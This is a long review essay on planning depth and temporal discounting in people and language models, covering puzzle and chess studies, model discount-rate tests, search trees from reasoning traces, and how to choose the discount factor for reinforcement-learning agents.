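Eluchans and colleagues gave people 90 puzzles on a phone. In each one, the player had 60 seconds to draw a path that collected every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others, the nearest gem lay in a dead end, so players who collected it too early got stuck.

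The researchers wrote eight planning programs. A program with depth n finds the shortest path through n gems, follows it and plans again. They defined a puzzle's required depth as the depth of the shallowest program that can solve it, which ranged from one to eight. They compared the programs with the number of gems people collected before first backtracking.

For each required depth, the program with exactly that depth was most often the best match for people. Eluchans and colleagues conclude that people adapt their planning to the problem and look no further ahead than they need to, but don't know how people judge the necessary depth in advance. People may estimate the depth roughly from the layout, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works.

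Part of the match may come from how the study classifies puzzles. Programs that plan below a puzzle's minimum depth can never solve it, and those that plan beyond it sometimes fail because they look for the shortest path through more gems. A person who succeeds at the first attempt will therefore tend to resemble the program with the minimum depth, however they found the path. When the researchers allowed for random moves, a program that always planned eight gems ahead matched people about as well as one that adapted its depth. The analysis also covers only the 65 of 160 participants who attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually willing to plan.

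People also preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when the preferred points were not on the shortest path. This preference can make up for a short planning depth because it leaves more ways to continue if the plan goes wrong.

### Planning in old age

In the spaceship task, Steffen and colleagues estimated an average planning depth of 2.1 steps for 25 adults under 40 and 1.8 steps for 27 adults over 60. The difference remained after they adjusted for spatial memory, processing speed and the time people took to choose. The older group also chose less consistently, with an average β of 1.1 compared with 1.8 for the younger group, and collected 38% of the possible points compared with 58%.

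The estimate for the older group is hard to interpret because the model would return a figure close to 1.8 even if the choices contained no information about planning depth. It starts by treating every available depth as equally likely, which gives an average of 1.5 in rounds with two steps and 2 in rounds with three, or 1.75 overall. Steffen and colleagues checked that the method could recover known depths from simulated choices, but those simulated players understood the task perfectly. A real player who plans three steps ahead but misremembers where a jump leads can look like a shallow planner.

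If older people do have a less reliable understanding of the task, planning less far ahead may make sense for them, as it did for the artificial agents that Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Branches that begin with a loss

People may also plan further along some branches of possible actions than others. Quentin Huys and colleagues studied this in 2012 and called it pruning, because the person cuts off a branch early. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* cites evidence that people prune in response to potential losses even when this leads to a worse result.

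Suppose one route brings a loss of 50, then gains of 30 and 60, for a total of 40. Another brings a gain of 10 at each of three steps, for a total of 30. A person who stops thinking about the first route when they see the loss will choose the second. Someone who plans only one or two steps ahead makes the same choice, and so does someone who considers all three steps but discounts each step by a factor γ below about 0.914.

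A second choice can narrow down the explanation. If the person chooses a route with rewards of 0, 0 and 40 over the steady 10s, they must have looked three steps ahead, so a short planning depth can't explain why they rejected the route with the loss. Discounting still could, because anyone with a γ between about 0.768 and 0.914 would make both choices.

### When a discount factor stands in for planning depth

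Some researchers treat a discount factor as a measure of how far ahead people plan. In *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024), people searched mazes for a hidden exit and tried to reach it in as few steps as possible. One of the models gives the cost of looking into a room as

C = s + pe + γ(1 − p)C′,

where s is the number of steps needed to see into the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, e is the average number of steps to the exit if it is, and C′ is the cost of the best way to continue if it isn't.

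In one maze, two rooms were equally far away and equally likely to contain the exit, but one was long and the other compact. Suppose the exit would be 4 more steps away on average in the long room and 2 in the compact one. Without discounting, the order makes no difference, because the person may have to visit both rooms. With a discount factor of γ, starting with the compact room is better by 1 − γ steps. This maze appeared twice in the experiment, and 71% and 68% of people chose the compact room first.

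Kryven and colleagues interpret a low γ as a short planning horizon. This is like treating γ as a chance of survival, except that at each step the person may stop thinking ahead, with probability 1 − γ, while the task continues. But someone who thinks through every step and cares less about later effort would have the same γ.

Decision times provide some evidence for the planning interpretation. In a second experiment with 100 people, those with a higher γ took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as one would expect if they planned more at the start. The effect was small. An increase in γ from 0.5 to 1 was associated with about a quarter of a second more on the first move. The analysis also seems to treat more than 2,300 first moves as independent, although each person made many of them, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Patient people may also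 be more willing to spend time thinking, whether or not they plan further ahead. The same experiment raises doubts about whether discounting is the right model, because a model that distorted probabilities instead had the highest correlation with people's choices.

A better test would offer a very large distant reward many times, like the earlier test for a cut-off. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the reward is five steps away. Someone who discounts will choose it every time if it is large enough, but someone whose planning stops at random will plan far enough ahead to consider it only about a third of the time, however large it is.

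### Why deeper planning might not bring patience

Two theories give good reason to expect deeper planners to be more patient. Gabaix and Laibson propose that noisy foresight causes discounting. If so, people with better foresight should discount less. *It will be worth it, in the end* presents no new data but proposes a related theory, in which people make fewer short-sighted choices if they simulate more of the future.

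But looking further ahead can reveal a reason to take a smaller sum now. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of someone who can have $100 today or $125 in four weeks. They expect to overdraw their bank account next week and pay a heavy fine, and their salary won't arrive until the fourth week. If the fine is more than $25 and the $100 would prevent it, they should take the $100 even if they don't discount future money. A person who doesn't foresee the fine may wait for the $125 and look more patient.

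People who plan only a few steps ahead are not necessarily impatient. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people simulate as many steps as they can manage, then add an estimate, learned from experience, of the value of everything that follows. Someone with good habits could therefore save for retirement without ever imagining retirement.

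### Tests of planning and patience in the same people

Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, looked for a relationship between planning and patience in 168 people who did two tasks. In one, participants chose between hypothetical sums of money now and larger sums later. The other, the two-step task, measures whether people choose by planning or by habit.

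In the two-step task, a person first picks one of two images. Each image usually leads to its own pair of further images, but occasionally to the other pair. The person then picks an image from the pair they reach and may win a reward. Suppose they win after an unusual transition. A person acting from habit tends to repeat their first choice, because it led to a reward. A person who plans switches to the other first image, because it is more likely to lead back to the winning pair.

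Solway and colleagues analysed the results with eight combinations of models, each applied to two separate groups and to both groups together. None of the 24 analyses showed a relationship between planning and discounting, so people who planned more were not clearly more or less patient.

This doesn't rule out a modest relationship. When the study appeared, nobody had tested how stable a person's planning score in the two-step task is over time. If the true correlation were 0.4, but chance variation within people gave each measure a reliability of only 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores would be 0.2. A standard test with 168 people would miss a correlation of that size about a quarter of the time. The task also has only two steps, so it measures how much people rely on planning, not how far ahead they can plan.

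Hunter, Bornstein and Hartley (2018), in *A common deliberative process underlies model-based planning and patient intertemporal choice*, argue that planning and patience are connected. They also used the two-step task, but measured how long people took to make choices about money to separate careful deliberation from a quick bias towards one option. They link planning to deliberation, whereas Solway and colleagues looked at the discount rate as a whole. Both results could be right if people who plan also deliberate more about money but other influences on the discount rate hide the connection.

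Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 strong Argentine chess players with 25 psychology students of similar age. The chess players chose the later reward 49% of the time and the students 24%. The players also solved 98% of the problems in a standard planning test, compared with 72% for the students.

Each person answered only three questions about delayed money, so the averages correspond to about 1.5 and 0.7 patient choices per person. Playing chess may make people more patient, or patient people may be more likely to become strong players. The chess players also did much better on a test of simple arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. One of the money questions offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, a return of nearly 12% in a month. Someone who works that out has a good reason to wait, however far ahead they usually plan. Enke and colleagues showed that some apparent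 impatience comes from errors in calculation.

It is also unclear which kind of patience planning should predict, because a person who waits for money may not wait for better health. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that measured discount rates for both money and health, and found only weak correlations between them. In one study that also asked about holidays, the correlation between discount rates for the three kinds of reward averaged 0.25. A single measure of planning is therefore unlikely to predict patience well for both money and health.

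### Can people learn to look further ahead?

Experiments that change how people think can avoid some of these problems. Solway and colleagues cite five studies in which people discounted less when researchers told them to think about the future while they chose. These studies show that imagining the future can affect patience, but not that impatient people normally fail to imagine it, because a prompt may make a later reward seem more vivid or attractive to people without changing how far ahead they plan.

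How people compare options can also affect their patience. Reeck et al. (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, encouraged people to compare the options' amounts with each other and their delays with each other, instead of considering each option as a whole. People then discounted future rewards substantially less and made patient choices faster, although most said being steered this way had not affected them.

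*A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias* (Lieder, Callaway and colleagues) describes a program that trains people to plan. They choose a three-step route through a network of hidden gains and losses, which they can pay $1 each to reveal. Each gain or loss is at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third. Checking two amounts at the first step and taking the better one gains $1.75 on average, less than the $2 it costs to check them. Doing the same at the last step gains $21 on average.

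A good planner therefore starts by checking the possible final rewards. People have to click to see each amount, so the program can track their planning as it happens. After a poor click, it makes them wait and shows them a better one.

In the first experiment, people who trained with the program earned an average of $36.20 per problem afterwards, compared with $24.60 for those who practised without it. By the end, 51% of the trained group used a far-sighted strategy, compared with 26% of the others, and nobody in the trained group still looked only at immediate rewards. The training also helped with a new five-step task, where the trained group averaged $37.40 and the others $27.40.

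Lieder and colleagues report that the benefit lasted at least 24 hours. The averages they give for that experiment, $39.90 and $39.10, are too close to produce the test result they report, so at least one figure is probably a misprint. In another experiment, people who had trained with the program did much better a day later than people who had only read about the strategy ($38.00 compared with $24.20). People who had watched a video of the strategy did just as well ($38.80), so people may need to see it in use but not practise it with feedback.

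The program teaches people where to look rather than to wait. Even the largest rewards were only a few moves away in a short game, so someone who discounts steeply from month to month would still have had good reason to pursue them. To find out whether better planning makes people more patient, researchers would need to train one group this way, leave another untrained, and then offer both real choices between sooner and later rewards. Lieder and colleagues left the effect on everyday decisions to future work.

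## How patient are language models, and how far ahead do they look?

On a standard questionnaire about money, several language models have given more patient answers than people do. But two of them seemed less patient than people when researchers varied the amounts, so a single discount rate probably doesn't describe them. In a board game, language models looked less than two moves ahead on average, and what they wrote about later moves had little effect on the move they chose.

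Patience and planning depth need separate tests. A choice between $50 today and $100 next month states both outcomes, so a model can answer without simulating anything. In a board game, a win in five moves counts as much as a win in two, so a player needs foresight but not patience.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. The newest, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in the first half of 2026, and later models may behave differently.

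### Patience on a questionnaire

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby. It has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum days or months later. Each choice tests whether k, the hyperbolic discount rate, is above or below a certain value. For example, someone takes $31 today over $85 in a week only if their k is above about 0.25. The estimated k is the value that fits the most answers.

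The researchers then tried a second method on two small models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each question, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed.

| Model or group | k from the questionnaire | Answers that fit this k | Questions where varying the sum changed the answer | Median k from those questions |
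|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| A Gemini model | 0.0016 | 93% | – | – |
| A Claude model | 0.0016 | 93% | – | – |
| People (control group) | 0.013 | 96% | – | – |

On the questionnaire, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply than people did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a range of three to eight, but the low end comes from a run in which they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $93 to $95 today to the models and $72 to people.

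The second method reverses the comparison. The same $100 is worth only $65 to Qwen3-4B, which has a k of 0.018, and $37 to Qwen3-8B, which has a k of 0.057. The figure for Qwen3-8B covers fewer than a third of the questions, because its answers to the rest never changed.

Asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering made its choices stranger. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing possible inflation. That choice implies a discount rate k above 2.7, more than a thousand times the rate from the questionnaire. Playing the heroin user, the model argued for taking $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, explaining that waiting might help with impulse control.

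None of these models received any money or had to wait for it. Their answers may reflect what people have written about patience, including advice to save and stories of recovery from addiction.

### Does a model have a discount rate at all?

One can calculate a discount rate from almost any set of answers, but it is useful only if it predicts other answers. The rate for Qwen3-4B did not predict the model's choices in another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. At k = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now, and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 option 97% of the time. The model may discount large sums less steeply than small ones, as people do, but then its answers about small sums are of little use for predicting how it would treat large ones.

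An average can also hide a model's lack of a clear preference. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option came second in the question. Haiku chose the ten-year payment every time when it came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Its average of 62% would look like mild patience on its own. Sonnet chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% of the time when it came first.

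GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more like agents with a discount rate. The order of the options changed their choices by less than ten percentage points, and the size of the reward mattered. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and always when it was $300,000 or more. Compared with taking $20,000 in six months, waiting for $100,000 gives a return of about 18% a year, and waiting for $300,000 gives about 33%. If GPT-5.4 has a discount rate for such choices, it is probably close to 18% a year. But the delays never varied, so this doesn't show how the model trades off delay against amount.

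Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the amount. They described the chance that a model chooses the later reward as

P = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r),

where d is the delay, r is the extra amount as a share of the sooner reward, and σ turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent where P is one half. For an agent with hyperbolic discounting that can have the sooner reward now, this happens when r = kd. With k = 0.01 per day, it wants 10% extra to wait ten days and 30% to wait thirty.

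With its built-in reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays than for shorter ones. An agent that always took the larger sum would accept any delay for the same tiny extra amount, so perfect patience can't explain this either. Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as expected, although it discounted only weakly over short ones.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models obey basic rules of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models followed these rules more often with their built-in reasoning than without it. This seems to conflict with the erratic answers that Qwen3-4B gave when Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked it to reason. The results may differ because asking a model to give reasons doesn't have the same effect as using a mode that developers have trained for reasoning.

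*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, reports the interest rate that a model's answers imply, along with a reliability score for how consistent those answers are. Suppose a model can have $100 now or a larger sum in a year. If it refuses $105 and $110 but accepts $115 and $120, its rate is between 10% and 15%. If it accepts $105 and $115 but refuses $110 and $120, averaging would still produce a rate, even though no rate fits those answers.

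Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the shapes of models' discount curves and found that hyperbolic curves fit better as models get larger. This could mean that larger models have more definite preferences about time, that they are better at reproducing human answers, or that they make the same compounding errors Enke and colleagues found in people. We can't tell which explanation is right from the fit alone.

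People's answers also depend on wording, as the hidden-zero effect shows. Rios-Sialer and colleagues contrast the models' erratic switch points with people's answers, which are more than 90% consistent. But that figure comes from the standard questionnaire, on which the models scored nearly as high. A fair comparison would vary the later sums for people too.

### A payment that arrives too late

In the investment experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, each of 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most versions of the question also stated a time horizon, the point at which the results would count. If the horizon is one, two or five years away, the ten-year payment arrives too late to count, so the model should take the $20,000 however patient it is.

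Each model answered 960 versions, which differed in the deadline, the amount, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
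| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a July 2025 version that answers without built-in reasoning, chose the late payment about half the time when the deadline was between one and five years. It nearly always picked whichever option was listed first, which explains the roughly even split. The original Qwen3-4B did worse as the deadline got longer, as if any mention of several years led it to favour the long-term option.

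In 95% to 100% of cases, several larger models took the payment that arrived in time. They included the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models use a simple cut-off, choosing the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years, and do not reason about when the money arrives. The experiment can't show this because the late payment always came at ten years, so a model that checked the payment date would switch at the same point. Moving that payment to four years would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that checks the date would then choose it under a five-year deadline.

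The smaller Claude models start to choose by the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But both payments arrive in time at those deadlines, so the choice depends on patience again. These models had no clear preference without a deadline either.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents how far away the deadline is, but its choice doesn't properly reflect this. When researchers examined the numbers the network computes as it reads a question, they found that time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered groups. The model's failure therefore doesn't seem to come from missing the deadline in the text.

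Researchers could also change the model's patience directly by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity at one layer. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to turn an even chance into 77%. Adding larger numbers made the text worse. This method wouldn't be enough to make the model pass the deadline test, because it shifts every answer in the same direction, while the right answer depends on the deadline.

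### Extracting a search tree from written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a more direct record of planning than they have for people. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used these records to study planning in four-in-a-row, the game from van Opheusden and colleagues' research. In the study, 27 models played each other, with four games per pair. The analysis leaves out 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The 14 it covers, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, all date from 2025 or earlier.

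GPT-5 turned each of 9,696 written traces into a tree. Each move the player considered became a first-level branch, the replies it expected became second-level branches, and so on. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces. The person's tree and GPT-5's had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of these traces and were identical in 75%.

The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. People playing the same game look an estimated four to six plies ahead, but that estimate comes from a model fitted to their moves, so it is not strictly comparable with the language models' figures. A language model may also anticipate moves without writing them down.

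Models that considered more first moves won more often. After Chen and colleagues controlled for this breadth, depth did not help predict which models won. But they tested only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort. It searched more and won more at the higher level, though the extra text may also have helped it read the board correctly.

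### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree. They scored positions by features such as two or three pieces in a line, and compared several ways of using the scores. A full-tree rule carried the scores back from the ends of the branches, assuming that each player makes the best move available. A myopic rule scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. A third rule combined the two:

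V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γV(s′),

where h(s) is the score of the position itself and V(s′) is the value of the best next move for whoever is to play. Here γ measures how much the deeper moves count, and has nothing to do with patience.

Suppose one move leads to a position that scores 5 but falls to −3 after the opponent's best reply, and another leads to a position that scores 2 and stays there. The first move is worth 5 − 8γ and the second is worth 2, so a player prefers the first when γ is below 0.375. The myopic rule (γ = 0) therefore picks the first move, and the full-tree rule (γ = 1) picks the second.

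For all 13 models with enough data, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule, and the best-fitting γ was close to zero. When the rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512.

A more general way of scoring positions gave a less extreme result. The best γ was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and both versions of GPT-OSS-120B. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but some models apparently give deeper moves a little weight.

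The myopic rule also involves some foresight. A player who counts the opponent's three in a row as a danger can avoid a loss on the next move without simulating that move. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the choice by deleting parts of it and making three of the models choose again. They always removed the final decision so that the model could not repeat it. Removing only the decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. They then also removed the analysis of one candidate move and restored it in stages. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models.

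| Analysis left in place for that candidate | When it was the chosen move | When it was the most-analysed other move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs that mention only the player's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, plus paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written analysis clearly affects which move the model chooses. Removing all of the analysis for the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Restoring the shallowest paragraphs was almost enough to bring the original choice back.

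This doesn't prove that the deeper analysis was useless. A model may work through several replies and then write that its candidate move looks strong. That verdict mentions only the first move, so it would count as a shallow paragraph, even if the deeper analysis led to it. A stricter test would delete the deeper moves as soon as the model writes them and let it continue reasoning.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out deep lines and not use them. It may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned to judge threats by simple rules. Its predictions may also be too unreliable to be worth using. A player that loses track of the board after three moves does better to ignore its predictions beyond that point, like the agents that plan with a poor model of their environment. A program could test this last explanation by showing the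 model the exact board after each move it considers. If the model had ignored deep lines only because its predictions were unreliable, it should then start to use them.

### Myopic traps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied a similar problem in tasks where an agent answers a question by following links through a network of facts, and the first step matters most. For example, the agent might start from a novel and have to find the river that runs through the town where its author was born. The right route goes from the novel to the author, then to the town, then to the river. A link from the novel to the river where it is set looks more relevant at first but leads to the wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues call such a step a myopic trap.

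They compared four ways of choosing a step, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

- Single-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- Simple lookahead follows each link for two steps and compares the totals.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates many routes and uses the results to revise the value of the first step.

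| Method | Falls into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovers after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice, which suggests that comparing more routes doesn't help if the wrong ones score higher. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them all to take the correct first step, and they all failed when forced into a trap.

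### What the propositions assume

Wang and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as a rule that scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one. They prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action a above action b, one can construct a task in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M on the following step. The rule picks a and gets 0, however large M is.

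Beam search fails in the same way. If it keeps eight routes and nine decoys all score higher than the right action, it drops that action before its reward appears. A planner that simulates one more step reaches the reward M and chooses b.

The proofs allow the scores to be completely unrelated to what happens later. If the score for b already reflected the later reward, the rule would choose b without any lookahead, just as an agent with exact value estimates needs to search only one step. The propositions therefore show only that a short-sighted score can be disastrous, and the evidence that language models have such scores comes from the trap experiment.

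Planners with a fixed depth have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues prove that in a task of H steps, a planner that simulates k steps and ignores everything later can lose at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. The worst case puts each reward one step beyond the planner's reach. In a task of 21 steps, a planner with a depth of three could miss five of the largest rewards.

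### How FLARE looks ahead

FLARE also has a depth of three by default. At each step it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The program simulates 16 routes, concentrating on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. The language model scores whole routes by comparing them with each other, and the program reuses old scores for very similar routes.
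4. Each action's value becomes the average score of the routes that include it.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, then plans again.

FLARE uses the language model's scores for whole routes as leaf estimates, so it can benefit from rewards beyond its third step if those scores reflect them.

The trap experiment used an 8B model, but Wang and colleagues tested FLARE's accuracy on four models. With one of two agent programs, replacing single-step choice with FLARE raised accuracy on a set of complex questions from 46.9% to 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.2% to 73.6% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini also improved. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons. However, all four models date from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length.

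The question-answering tasks are also unusually favourable to planning, because the agent knows exactly where each link leads and the network always contains a route to the answer. In most real tasks, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions, and its errors can compound as it searches deeper.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE with GPT-4o mini in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for an agent that reasoned and acted one step at a time. But an agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. Such training may therefore provide much of the same benefit as search, by teaching a model to give higher scores to actions that lead to better results later. If so, models with more of this training may fall into fewer traps than Llama 3.1 8B did.

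## How should the discount rate of an artificial agent be set?

The right discount factor γ depends on its purpose. If the designer values early rewards more than late ones, γ is part of the goal, and its value should come from facts about the task and the people the agent serves. If the designer uses γ only because it helps the agent learn, they can tune it like any other setting, but should evaluate the agent on undiscounted reward.

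A γ below 1 often helps with learning. It keeps returns finite, speeds up computation and can stop an agent from relying too much on a poor model. To check whether they are using γ as a learning setting, designers can ask whether they would raise it if they had unlimited data and computing power. If they would, they are.

### When a learning setting replaces the goal

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which discounting stops an agent from ever reaching its goal. The agent starts at one end of a row of six positions and has to get to the other. Waiting at the start costs 1 per step. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then the costs stop.

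Without discounting, the total penalty for reaching the goal is 15, while the penalty for waiting grows without limit. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 11.4 for reaching the goal and 10 for waiting forever, so the agent waits. It also waits at every other γ between 0 and about 0.916. More training would not help, because waiting is optimal for the problem as the designer specified it.

Discounting can also make an agent choose a worse routine. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that picks the worse of two loops, the printer loop, whenever γ is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803. This threshold would result if the printer loop gave a reward of 5 every five steps and the other loop gave 20 every ten. The other loop then yields twice as much reward per step, but at γ = 0.7 its discounted value is only 0.58, compared with 1.01 for the printer loop.

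A higher γ fixes both examples, but no value below 1 is safe for every task. The lowest safe value for a given task is its Blackwell discount factor, which designers rarely know.

The opposite mistake is to tune γ as a learning setting when it represents a real chance that the process will end. Suppose a process has a 10% chance of ending after each step, but the designer trains the agent in a simulator that never stops. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the agent's score in the simulator. In real use, the agent then turns down an immediate reward of 10 to wait five steps for a reward of 15 that it will collect only 59% of the time.

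### Reasons to discount in the objective

One reason to discount is a real risk that the process will end. A delivery robot with a 1% chance of breaking down for good each day should give tomorrow's deliveries a weight of 0.99.

A constant γ is a poor fit if the agent can affect the risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) note in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that danger may depend on the agent's policy as well as its environment. If the robot breaks down more often when it drives fast, the designer should include breakdowns in the model of the task, so that the agent can learn to slow down. The designer should then leave this risk out of γ, because counting it twice would give tomorrow's deliveries a weight of 0.98.

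Early rewards can also be worth more because someone can invest them. If a trading program's owner can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the program should use a γ of 1/1.05 per year. This reason doesn't apply to rewards that nobody can invest, such as a patient's comfort.

The person the agent works for may also be impatient. If each day of delay makes a repair worth 10% less to a customer, the agent should use a γ of 0.9 per day. When there are several independent reasons to discount, their factors multiply, so a 1% daily risk of breakdown and this customer's impatience together give a γ of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

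Small errors in γ matter a great deal when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant income that lasts forever worth over 10% more.

### Average reward for tasks that never end

Managing a warehouse or cooling a data centre has no natural end, and an operator may want it done as well next year as this week. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that designers should drop discounting in such tasks and have the agent maximise its average reward per step. In the two-loop example, the averages are 1 and 2, so the agent picks the better loop and the designer doesn't have to choose a γ.

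An agent of this kind values an action a in state s by comparing it with the average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ + E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where ρ is the best possible average reward, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. With ρ = 2, going around the printer loop once earns 5 but uses up five steps, in which the agent could have averaged 10. The agent therefore counts the printer loop as a loss of 5. It has a reason to hurry even without discounting, because it could be earning something else in that time.

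Average reward ignores one-off losses, however large, so a designer who cares about them needs a further rule, such as Blackwell optimality.

Learning is also harder to guarantee without γ. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* that the errors in an agent's values may not shrink with each round of Bellman's rule unless the influence of the starting state fades over time. Suppose the agent's next state has a 10% chance of being drawn from the same fixed distribution, whatever the agent does. The spread between the largest and smallest errors then shrinks to at most 90% of its previous size in each round, much as it would at γ = 0.9.

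Many tasks lack this guarantee, so Roger and colleagues penalise the agent for straying from a reference policy whose long-run behaviour is known not to depend on where it starts. A stronger penalty can speed up learning, but it also moves the learned values further from the true ones.

### Does discounting define an objective at all?

Naik and colleagues have a more basic objection to discounting in endless tasks. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. Most large agents can't, so they use a neural network or another approximation that can represent only some policies. It is possible that none of these policies is best in every state.

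Suppose a process alternates between states A and B whatever the agent does. Going left pays 4 in A and nothing in B, while going right pays nothing in A and 3 in B. The agent should go left in A and right in B, but its network can't tell the two states apart, so it has to go the same way in both. At γ = 0.5, its two options have these values:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward per step |
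|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Always right | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.5 |

Going left is better from A and going right is better from B, so the definition doesn't establish which is better overall. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each state.

One option is to score a policy only by its value in the state where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a life that may be very long. Another is to weight each state's value by the share of time the agent spends there. In the example, this gives an average value of 4 for going left and 3 for going right. Each is the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ, and this relation holds in general. Since γ scales every policy's score by the same factor, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the objective ranks policies by their average reward.

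The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims somewhat more than this argument supports. The discounted return from the starting state is a definite objective, and it is the right one if the process may really end soon. Naik and colleagues show only that discounted values alone don't determine which approximate policy is best.

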